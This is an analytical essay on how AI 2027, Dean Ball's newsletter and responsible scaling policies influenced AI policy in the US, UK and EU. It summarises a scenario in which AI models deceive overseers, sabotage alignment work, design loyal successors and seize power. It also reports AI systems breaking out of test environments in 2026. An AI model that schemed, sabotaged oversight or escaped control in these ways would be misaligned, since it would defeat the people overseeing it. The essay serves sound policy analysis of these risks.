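In AI 2027, alignment fails gradually. OpenBrain trains its models to be honest, but it can reward honesty only where it can check the answer. Elsewhere, it rewards answers that look good. Agent-3 learns to please its overseers. Agent-4, after far more training to succeed at difficult tasks, wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an obstacle. It plans to design its successor to be loyal to Agent-4.

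In AI 2027, people can no longer read the reasoning of the AI model Agent-3. Current models mostly reason by writing text. Each token, a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of about 100,000, can carry at most about 16.6 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back through its own network, which could carry more than 1,000 times as much. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese" and concedes that the story would be considerably more hopeful if AI kept reasoning in plain English.

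The safety team catches Agent-4 anyway. When the team adds random noise to the model, its work on some alignment tasks improves, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. DeepCent, which has stolen Agent-2, is two months behind.

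In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, the US and China hand more and more control to their AI systems, and the two systems make a deal. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The government also takes computing power from rival American companies and gives it to OpenBrain, which keeps the US ahead during the slowdown. Humans survive, but a very small group controls the most powerful technology ever built. The authors prefer slowing down to racing, but they say neither ending is a recommendation.

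### What Vance told Douthat

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Later that month Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance at the US embassy in Rome, mostly about immigration. He also asked Vance about AI, and Mowshowitz reproduces much of that exchange.

Vance began with jobs, where he expected fairly slow change, and pointed out that there are more bank tellers now than before cash machines. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots. He then imagined a world in which no bank account was safe and AI had disabled communications in space. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he added, though he hadn't listened to the podcast.

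Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and mentioned the arms race. Vance said he didn't know. If the US paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He said Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He also said the government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo and the Catholic Church would.

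Vance never named *AI 2027*, but the description fits nothing else. He said that he had read the essay within weeks of its release, which is rare for an informal text. This is the weakest form of stated influence, because he did not say that the essay had changed his mind or connect it to any decision. He plainly disagreed with it about jobs, since in the scenario companies have almost stopped hiring programmers by July 2027.

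### The timeline model and its critics

The year in AI 2027's title came partly from a forecast of when AI would become a superhuman coder. One input was an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 suggested that the doublings might keep getting faster.

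In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of the main targets was its accelerating version, in which each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, and the infinite series adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, at which point the curve reaches tasks of infinite length.

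This makes the model oddly insensitive to how good AI is today. Suppose AI can now do 15-minute tasks and needs to reach tasks of about eight working years, which takes 16 doublings. The accelerating curve gets there in 33 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, it would need ten more doublings but would still get there in 37 months. With a steady four-month doubling time, those ten doublings would add 40 months. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the assumption that progress accelerates, which titotal argued was poorly justified and fitted the past data badly.

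Lifland replied for the AI 2027 team, accepting several of the errors but defending acceleration as plausible. AI 2027's July 2025 update pushed the model's median date back by a year and a half, and in December the team replaced a graph on the site because they had made a mistake in generating its main curve. Vance had read the essay before any of this. Readers like him would learn of the corrections only if somebody passed them on, and people are less likely to share a correction to a supplement than a story about the end of the world.

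### The reaction when the date moved

By November 2025 Kokotajlo was publicly giving later dates. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus responded with *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He had called the scenario a work of fiction when it appeared, and now complained that American policy and much of the economry were based on a fantasy. He also thought stories of imminent AGI helped OpenAI and Anthropic raise money. By Marcus's account, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was furious and felt the authors had misled him with a false forecast.

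Krishnan's reaction suggests that people in the White House had noticed the essay, but it does not show which decisions the essay affected. Marcus made a larger but weaker claim, that the White House took its cues from podcasts whose hosts had embraced *AI 2027* and refused to have him on to rebut it. The Commission had called for an AGI race before *AI 2027* was published, and American controls on chip exports to China date from 2022.

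Part of the dispute over AI 2027 was about what its title meant. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the site saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2026 a 10 percent chance, 2027 20 percent, 2028 12 percent and 2029 9 percent, and spread the rest over later decades. Her modal year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes one half. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when the essay came out. The distinction is sound, but the authors chose a title with a single year in it, which was bound to suggest more confidence than they had.

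A self-assessment of AI 2027's predictions for 2025, done early in 2026, found that progress on quantifiable measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research, and had predicted that one company would lead by three to nine months when the real gap was two months at most. At that pace, the superhuman coder predicted for 23 months after publication would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028.

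As of December 2026, AI 2027's predictions have a mixed record. Its original model implied that AI would by now complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take a person about three working weeks. Models are well short of that, though they often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, but has not fully automated that research. In the scenario, China's labs merge into a state-led collective in mid-2026, which has not happened. They are some months behind the American labs, close to the six months that AI 2027 predicted.

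In cybersecurity, real events have come sooner than in AI 2027. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain first withholds a model because of its dangers, Agent-2, in January 2027. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model, which is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected partners in April 2026. In July 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. In the scenario, Agent-2 is capable of something similar but does not do it.

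AI 2027 was too fast on several measures and roughly right about the order of events. Its boldest claims, about a superhuman coder and what follows, start in March 2027, so it is too early to judge them. The postponement has not vindicated Marcus, who wrote that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term and that Kokotajlo now agreed it was unlikely this decade. The forecast moved later in 2025 but had moved earlier again by August 2026, when Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a site on law and national security, that 2030 was a rather late date for superintelligence and that he expected it sooner. Larsen's median was 2030.

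### AI 2040 and Anthropic's 2028 scenarios

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which uses the same format to recommend a policy. Its six authors, led by Larsen, describe what would happen if governments followed their advice. They call the method "scenario scrutiny". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody writes them out year by year.

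In this story, companies could reach superintelligence in 2030 if they went as fast as possible, but governments delay it until 2040. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over whether to race or seek a deal. The US and China then agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and in the open. Axios's *First look* reported Kokotajlo's view that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. The slowdown is meant to leave time to deal with loss of control, which he ranks first among the dangers, and with concentrated power, war, unemployment and bioweapons.

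The authors knew that Congress was gridlocked and that the Trump administration had only just begun to take AI safety seriously. Kokotajlo said it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Soon afterwards, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the timing alone doesn't show that the recommendations influenced the petition, and the July break-outs had also given the signatories reason to worry.

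Anthropic had borrowed the scenario form two months earlier in *2028* (2026), which presents two futures that depend on what American policymakers do. In one, they close the loopholes in chip export controls, stop Chinese labs from copying American models by training on their outputs, and speed up the use of AI in democracies. The US and its allies hold a lead of 12 to 24 months, and democracies set the rules. In the other, policymakers do nothing, Chinese labs catch up using American chips, and the Chinese Communist Party automates repression.

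Much of the case rests on figures about chips. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027, and a study finding that tighter controls would leave the US with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because a close race gives companies reason to skip safety tests and governments reason to put off regulation. Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects the talks to go better if the US is in a strong position.

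Anthropic's essay presents a narrower range of futures than *AI 2027*. Neither of its two futures depends on whether anyone can control the AI, and the United States and China don't slow down together in either. Both assume transformative AI by 2028, which makes acting now seem essential. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy and direct access to officials. Three successive administrations have restricted chip exports to China, so if the controls tighten further, it will be very hard to tell what the essay contributed.

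### Whether the race travels further than the warning

Critics of these essays say that officials come away wanting to beat China and forget the part about losing control of AI. That complaint only partly applies to *Situational Awareness*, because Aschenbrenner wanted the US to win. Officials who took that from the essay understood him correctly, though they may have skipped what he wrote about security and alignment. Anthropic's essay is also openly about keeping a lead.

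*AI 2027* is the better test, since its authors meant to describe a danger. It shows rivalry making everyone reckless. Each time the safety team asks OpenBrain to stop, somebody answers that DeepCent is close behind. But events in the story make that answer persuasive, because China steals the model, American spies and diplomats fail to remove the threat, and even the good ending depends on the US staying ahead. A reader who already distrusts China will find plenty here to confirm that distrust.

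On the unfavourable reading of the Vance interview, this is what happened. He had just read AI 2027, in which the fear of falling behind China leads to human extinction, and when Douthat asked about a pause, his first thought was of falling behind China. If officials think the only alternative to a Chinese victory is to keep racing, they will reject a pause.

Mowshowitz reads the same answer more hopefully. Vance objected to pausing alone but did not dismiss a pause altogether. Mowshowitz thinks Vance is open to one if it were needed and China joined in, and calls this a lot better than he would have expected. Washington had seen most new technologies as a contest with China for years before *AI 2027*, so on this view it is surprising that a vice president would discuss a pause at all.

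The interview doesn't establish whether *AI 2027* influenced Vance, because Douthat raised both the pause and the arms race in his question. Vance also held his view of the race before the essay appeared. Two months earlier, at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. *AI 2027* was therefore not the source of that view, and there is only slight evidence that its warning influenced him. The fears he raised unprompted, about hacking and hostile systems in space, may come partly from the essay, but they may also come from intelligence briefings.

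The favourable reading seems somewhat closer to what Vance said, since he answered "I don't know" when he could have said no. Kokotajlo now thinks *AI 2040* concedes too much to the race. In its scenario, almost nothing important happens in the US until the deal with China. He told Lawfare he might regret this, because China hawks say the US can't regulate its own companies until China does the same, and he thinks a deal would be easier if the US had already started.

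## Writers who were appointed to government

A writer with a government job can put an argument straight into a draft policy, whereas an outside writer depends on officials who can ignore what they read, as Vance could with *AI 2027*. The best-documented case is Dean Ball, who wrote a newsletter about AI, joined the White House in April 2025 and became the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI strategy.

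The route to appointment starts with regular public writing, which shows strangers what an author knows and thinks. An official reads the work, or an intermediary passes it to the official and recommends the author. The official needs someone to write policy on the author's subject and hires the author.

Appointing a writer to government can bring far more of his thinking into policy than citing him can. An aide who cites a post takes one number or clause from it, while a writer in office brings opinions on dozens of questions, including some he never published, and can defend them when other departments object. But officials mostly hire writers they agree with, so posts that get an author a job under one president may rule him out under the next. When a policy resembles its drafter's old posts, he may not have persuaded anybody, since the administration may have picked him because he already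 agreed with it.

### How Ball got the job

Ball had worked at think tanks for about ten years, mostly managing other people's research, when he decided in 2023 to write about AI policy full time. He feared that governments would use talk of AI doom as a pretext to control computing. In *One Down, Many To Go* (2024), an essay on the site of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, he recalls that an employer turned him down for a "dream job" on 8 January 2024. He started his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, within 24 hours.

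Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, had 40 subscribers at first and more than 3,200 by December 2024. When he announced his White House job there in April 2025, he had published 75 essays and had more than 7,500 readers. ChinaTalk reported an audience more than eight times as large at the end of that year. Ball drew some of the attention by criticizing SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models.

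Dean Ball described his hiring in *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A week or two after the November 2024 election, Ball published a post on what he thought the new administration should do. He says he would have recommended much the same to Kamala Harris, but with less hope of seeing it happen. The post did reasonably well, and people he knew who were joining the administration got in touch. After "a lot of different social interactions", he spoke to Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), who asked if he wanted to join the government.

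OSTP has a small budget, set by Congress, so it borrows many of its staff from universities, nonprofits and other parts of government. Arranging this for Ball took months after he received the offer. The last steps then happened so quickly that he found out only on his last day at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, that he was leaving.

Tethics & Chill's *After America's AI Action Plan*, a listing for an online talk, says that Ball "essentially wrote his way into the White House". His own account supports a weaker claim, that the post prompted calls from people he already knew and the offer came out of conversations. Ball also didn't make the hiring decision, so a statement from Kratsios that he had read the newsletter and that it mattered would be better evidence. As a writer, Ball has some reason to credit his writing, though his account is more believable because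 it includes the social contacts.

### Drafting the Action Plan

Trump ordered an AI action plan in his first days in office, before Ball arrived, and OSTP led the writing. Ball told Frazier and Rozenshtein on *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast on AI law, that OSTP recruited him on the understanding that he would lead the drafting.

OSTP can't order agencies to do anything and doesn't control their budgets, but it did control the draft of the AI Action Plan. Ball explains in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that this matters because every agency sends in comments, and the person who "holds the pen" decides between those that conflict.

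Ball wrote most of the first draft in his first two weeks or so. He estimates that by late April it was about 75 percent similar to the version the White House published on 23 July. He spent most of the time in between getting agencies to agree. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks and partly because he didn't want the whole federal government commenting on everything. This meant running 20 to 40 negotiations at once. He also had AI models play the agencies to help him prepare for their objections.

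The finished document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), contains more than 90 recommendations. Ball has written in Hyperdimensional that he was not its sole author, "not by a mile", although he drafted it from the first blank page. Some of the material came from the more than 10,000 public comments the government received after requesting them. Ball says a few, such as some on electricity for data centres, were extremely useful to him.

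Ball told Statecraft that he had done most of the research for the Plan before he joined the government, which is the best evidence that his earlier work shaped it. On his first day he might have had 20 or 30 minutes to think about a request, and by the end of the first month he was lucky to have five. He advises anyone going into government to arrive with ideas "fully baked". A weekly newsletter is a good way to develop them, because readers write in to point out mistakes. Ball missed this public criticism once he was in government.

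Ball could decide much about how to pursue American dominance in AI, but not whether to pursue it, because the president wanted it. Ball says that staffers who think they know better than the president do not get far. Before hiring people, the personnel office tested whether they could predict what position Trump would take on questions he had probably never considered, such as legal liability for AI.

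### Ball's earlier posts and the Plan's text

Ball's writing and the Plan match most closely on testing. In early 2025, mass dismissals of recently hired federal staff threatened to empty the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested frontier models. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, Ball argued that the government should keep the institute and increase its funding. He wanted it to keep measuring whether models could help malicious people cause catastrophes, and later to "help to seed a broader ecosystem of evaluation tools" for ordinary businesses. The Plan gives the same body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a leading role in testing frontier models for national security risks, and includes a section on building an "evaluations ecosystem".

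The Plan does not include the extra money proposed in Ball's post. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that the Plan did not explicitly ask for agency budgets to be reallocated. It also omits the post's main example, in which a hospital's technology chief wants AI to update health records but has no good way to tell whether it is reliable. Ball had hoped to include a case study on hospital record-keeping but ran out of time, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

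Ball's writing also matches the Plan well on research into AI risks, though this match is less distinctive. Shortly after the election, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that major risks, alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) deserved serious scientific work, but not yet strict regulation. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity among the Plan's priorities.

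In the same post, Ball attacked the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for trying to cover everything from catastrophic failures to bias and the environment. The White House plan recommends removing the guide's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. This only partly addresses Ball's complaint, because he objected mainly to states writing the guide into their laws and did not mind an unfocused guide if it stayed voluntary. Many Republicans already disliked those references, so the recommendation need not have come from his newsletter.

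Ball's views differ most clearly from the president's on state law. In a post republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball says he had warned about state over-regulation almost since the newsletter began. Yet in December 2024 he told a reporter that a moratorium on state AI laws would fail politically and was also wrong as policy. The Plan recommends steering federal AI funds away from states with burdensome rules, but it doesn't propose a moratorium. Trump went further in his speech at the launch and called for a federal framework that would override state laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium three weeks before the launch, so the Plan might well have left it out whoever drafted it.

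The Plan also encourages open-source AI, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes. Ball had co-written an article on that subject for Just Security in November 2024, but so many people around Trump favoured open models that the overlap is weak evidence of the article's influence.

The Plan omits one of Ball's most developed proposals, "private governance", in which the government would license private bodies to oversee AI developers, and developers who signed up would gain protection from lawsuits. Ball finished an essay on the idea the weekend before he announced his job. It would have needed legislation, and the Plan was limited to what agencies could do with their existing powers and budgets. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that everything he deeply cared about and pushed for made it into the Plan, so presumably he did not push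 for this.

Ball's posts resemble the draft because he wrote both, but he would have taken the same opinions into government if he had never published them. Publishing them mattered mainly because it helped him get the job, so the way to judge their influence is to compare the plan with the one somebody else would have written. Trump's order guaranteed a plan, and almost any drafter would have called for data centres and less regulation. The sections on interpretability and evaluations are more likely to be there because of Ball, since a drafter with no interest in them could probably have left them out without upsetting the president.

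The Plan's recommendations are not binding. Ball calls it a "should" document with no "shalls", and he left before agencies had carried out much of it. His influence on the drafting is unusually well documented, because readers can compare his own statement and his dated posts with the official text, but that is a separate matter from how much effect the Plan later had.

### Ian Hogarth and the UK taskforce

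The British case is harder to assess. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published "AI Nationalism" on his own website in 2018. He predicted that governments would treat machine learning as a source of national power, and he regretted that Britain had let Google buy the AI company DeepMind. In April 2023 he wrote a long essay for the Financial Times calling on governments to slow down the companies racing towards "God-like AI". That June the government appointed him to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November and is now the AI Security Institute.

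The second essay was a newspaper piece, not informal writing. Ministers had already announced a taskforce in March, so the essay cannot explain why it existed. The essay may help explain why they chose Hogarth, but that inference rests on timing. He had also invested in dozens of AI companies and, since 2018, had co-written the *State of AI Report*, a widely read annual survey. Either could have brought him to a minister's attention.

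Hogarth's appointment may have affected what the taskforce did. The government had at first presented it largely as a way to build British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Under Hogarth it concentrated on recruiting researchers to test other people's models for dangerous capabilities, which fits the worries in his essay. By then the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was also turning towards safety. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May and was planning a summit on AI safety.

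Other British writers had access to government in these years, and their careers explain it at least as well as their posts do. Dominic Cummings had blogged for years about science and the civil service before Boris Johnson made him chief adviser in 2019, but he had also run the winning campaign to leave the EU. Once in office, he used the blog in January 2020 to invite data scientists, economists and assorted "weirdos" to apply for jobs in Downing Street. James Phillips had been a science adviser in Downing Street before he argued on Substack in 2023 for a larger British effort on advanced AI. Matt Clifford wrote a newsletter, *Thoughts in Between*, while running an investment firm. He helped to organise the 2023 summit and later wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

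The EU has no well-known counterpart to Ball or Hogarth, possibly in part because of how it recruits. Permanent officials usually have to pass a standardised competition, and the Commission's AI Office has advertised specialist posts with set requirements for qualifications and experience. A popular newsletter counts for little in either process. Commissioners have more freedom in choosing their personal advisers, so a writer could be appointed that way. But EU laws pass through three institutions, and nobody leads the drafting for as long as Ball did.

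### Objections to hiring writers

Ball's career is some evidence that his writing mattered less than his connections. His biography at the Foundation for American Innovation lists senior positions at the Hoover Institution, the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and the Manhattan Institute, all well connected on the American right. He also sat on the board of the Alexander Hamilton Institute, which describes Hyperdimensional as the result of a grant he received to write a column on AI. Ball says he started it "on a lark". Both accounts may be true. An unknown writer with no grant and no friends in the new administration might have published the same posts without getting any response.

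On the other hand, Ball had most of these connections in January 2024, and they had not got him the think tank job. He had no formal background in policy writing then. Fifteen months later he was in the White House, having added mainly the newsletter and the contacts that came with it. According to his profile at Roots of Progress, which supports writers on science and technology, his earlier work also showed him the inside of government and taught him to tell stories to non-specialists. He most likely needed both the posts and the contacts.

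A second worry is that governments that recruit from newsletters will get fluent, combative people who may not be good at the rest of the job. Ball more or less concedes the last point. He left after four months, partly because his first child was on the way and partly because he expected to do only "a b plus job" of implementing the Plan. He has said that his first meeting with the agencies was a disaster, which a more experienced colleague rescued, but that he soon improved. This may not matter much for a drafting job, since OSTP could bring in others to implement the Plan. It matters more that recruiting from newsletters overlooks people who can't publish, such as civil servants and AI company staff with confidentiality agreements.

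Ball's combative post after the election mocked the Democrats' "everything is everything" politics, which is unlikely to have hurt his chances with a Republican administration. But Labenz, who disagreed with him about SB 1047, was impressed that Ball moderated his criticism as the bill changed. A public record also makes an official easier for outsiders to examine than one who has never published anything. FedScoop's report on the appointment, *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor*, drew on his blog for his views.

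The conflict of interest is more serious. Ball went back to his newsletter and the Foundation for American Innovation, and METR's team page *Dean Ball* lists him as an adviser. He then joined OpenAI to lead a new team on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance. His announcement, quoted in Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*, gave a starting date of 6 July 2026, about eleven months after he left the White House. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* notes that the company gained someone who knows government.

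Officials and newsletter writers who might want a job at an AI company have a reason to avoid annoying one. Ball's ethics training made clear that nobody could pay for his lunch, but it is much harder to guard against the influence of a possible future employer. Nothing in his accounts of drafting the Plan suggests that he favoured OpenAI, and the Plan's support for open models helps OpenAI's rivals at least as much as it helps OpenAI.

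Defenders of such moves can argue that governments need people who understand the companies. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that even after working in the White House he did not know "tremendously more" than Labenz about what went on inside the companies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Axios that it was good that the company and Ball would not always agree. An employer can easily promise this, but Ball's archive is a better safeguard because readers can compare what he writes now with what he wrote before he worked for either the White House or OpenAI. They would notice if he reversed himself, but might not notice if he stopped raising a subject.

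Hogarth already had a conflict of interest when he was appointed, because he had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies whose work the taskforce might examine. A conflict that predates an appointment is easier to deal with, because an incoming official can declare his shares and sell them.

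## From blog proposals to legal duties: safety frameworks and compute thresholds

Ball took his ideas into government himself, but the inventors of the responsible scaling policy drafted none of the statutes that made their idea law. In such a policy, which most people now call a frontier safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A small group of alignment researchers worked the idea out in 2023. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted versions of it, and the EU had included one in the code that accompanies its AI Act. The American laws left out the promise to stop, which was central to the original proposal.

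### The post and the company policy that preceded it

ARC Evals, now called METR, published its proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023. Under the proposal, a good policy has five parts: limits (the test results that would make it unsafe to continue), protections, evaluations, a planned response if a model crosses the limits, and ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its promises.

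One of its examples is a model that could talk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a bioweapon. The developer would not deploy this model, even internally, unless it was confident that no user could get such help. It would also stop developing more models with these abilities until it was confident that nobody could steal the model's weights.

ARC Evals hoped that this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt only if tests found something dangerous. The approach works only if the tests are good enough to detect danger, and ARC Evals admitted that the science was very new.

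Anthropic had adopted a policy of this kind a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic (2023) credited the framework that ARC Evals was developing with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had founded its parent organisation. It also mentioned emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on US rules for handling dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models' capabilities.

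Under the policy, Anthropic would run its evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation, and every three months to catch other improvements. It aimed to make the tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model just under the trigger in one test would have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, less than the sixfold increase at which Anthropic expected danger.

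Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting a trust set up to represent the public interest. But nobody outside the company could punish it for breaking the policy, and Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that disaster was likely.

The post cannot have produced Anthropic's policy, because the policy came out first. The idea reached Anthropic through ARC Evals' private advice, which Anthropic acknowledged in writing. Politicians had heard of it too. The post's first footnote links to a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release from Scott Wiener, the California state senator who later wrote SB 53. Both already discussed responsible scaling. The post gave people outside these conversations a public definition, which they soon quoted and criticised.

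### A route to a pause, or a substitute for one

In October 2023, writers on LessWrong and related forums argued over whether these policies would lead to a pause in AI development or give companies an excuse to avoid one.

Evan Hubinger, who had joined Anthropic from an alignment institute, was hopeful about responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he welcomed campaigns for a pause but complained that they lacked "any sort of coherent policy position". He thought an RSP was the necessary first step because it specified in advance what would make a company stop and what would let it start again.

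Christiano was more guarded. In his own post, he expected good policies to reduce the risk considerably and make effective regulation easier, but said a global, enforced pause would reduce the risk further. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had helped ARC Evals with its wording, said he would have the whole world pause immediately if it were up to him, but saw the policies as a compromise with people who disagreed. He is married to the president of Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy.

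Siméon Campos criticized the policies by comparing them with ordinary risk management. Engineers in other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable, expressed as a probability of some amount of harm, and then have to show that their risk is below that limit. The scaling policies started with capabilities and gave no probabilities. He also objected to the name, which made scaling sound responsible by definition, and preferred "voluntary safety commitments". Other critics rejected the idea of a compromise because a position halfway between safe and unsafe may still be unsafe.

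*Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an index of the debate compiled for LessWrong, lists Christiano's post with 221 points from readers' votes and Campos's with 123, so the critics also had a large audience. The critics got the proposal changed, too. An early copy of the post, ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*, calls such policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. On 26 October ARC Evals replaced this with the more modest claim that good policies would reduce the risk compared with business as usual. It added that voluntary commitments would not be enough, that it had designed the policies for companies, not policymakers, and that it did not intend them "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future".

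### From a British menu to the Seoul commitments

The next day the British government published its own version, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes nine practices. The first, "responsible capability scaling", calls for companies to set risk thresholds in advance, decide which safeguards each one requires, and "make preparations to pause" if a model crosses a threshold without those safeguards in place.

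This is recognisably the ARC Evals proposal, but weaker, because companies would prepare to pause without promising to do so. The government also said that nobody should read the paper as "government policy that must be enacted". In other respects the officials improved on Anthropic's version. They wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They also wanted companies to tell governments when a model crossed a threshold, and again before releasing it.

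Published documents give some evidence of where capability scaling came from, though they do not trace it to the post in particular. Six of the nine practices came from promises leading companies had made to the White House in July 2023, but capability scaling was not one of the six. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, called it a new framework that several companies were already putting into action. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, treats Anthropic's policy as the original example.

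Officials also knew the idea's inventors. Hogarth's taskforce had named ARC Evals as a partner and Christiano as an adviser in early September, and Christiano was on the panel that reviewed a companion paper on frontier risks, according to the UK government (2023). The idea probably reached civil servants through these contacts, and might have done so even if ARC Evals had never published anything.

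At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured firmer commitments from 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below them (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

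The Seoul text is stronger than the British paper, and it committed companies that had never had a scaling policy to publish one by the next summit, in early 2025. But each company chose its own thresholds, had to explain only how, "if at all", outsiders would be involved in judging its risks, and faced no penalty for breaking its commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the first three company policies all included conditions for halting development and deployment, so the Seoul text extended to other companies what those three had already promised.

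### The EU's version

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had advised the British technology secretary. They finished in July 2025, after nine months and several rounds of comments from companies and campaigners.

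The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company that signs to define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. The company must also allow a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail. It "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and reassess the risks.

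Here the original proposal is almost unchanged, and the outside check is much stronger. Before releasing a model, the company has to send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying that decision. It must also give the office an unredacted copy of its framework and give independent evaluators free access to its models, including versions with fewer safeguards. The company still decides what counts as acceptable, which Campos criticized in the 2023 policies, but it now has to persuade the AI Office.

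Signing is optional, and Meta refused. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

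### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the country's first law on frontier AI safety. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Loss of control is one of the causes it covers.

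SB 53 made publishing a safety framework a legal duty rather than a voluntary practice, but it leaves most of the contents to the company. A developer must describe how it sets its thresholds and how it considers its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. The law requires it to pause when a model crosses a threshold only if its own framework does. It must also describe its use of outside assessors, though it could presumably answer that it has none. If it makes an important change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

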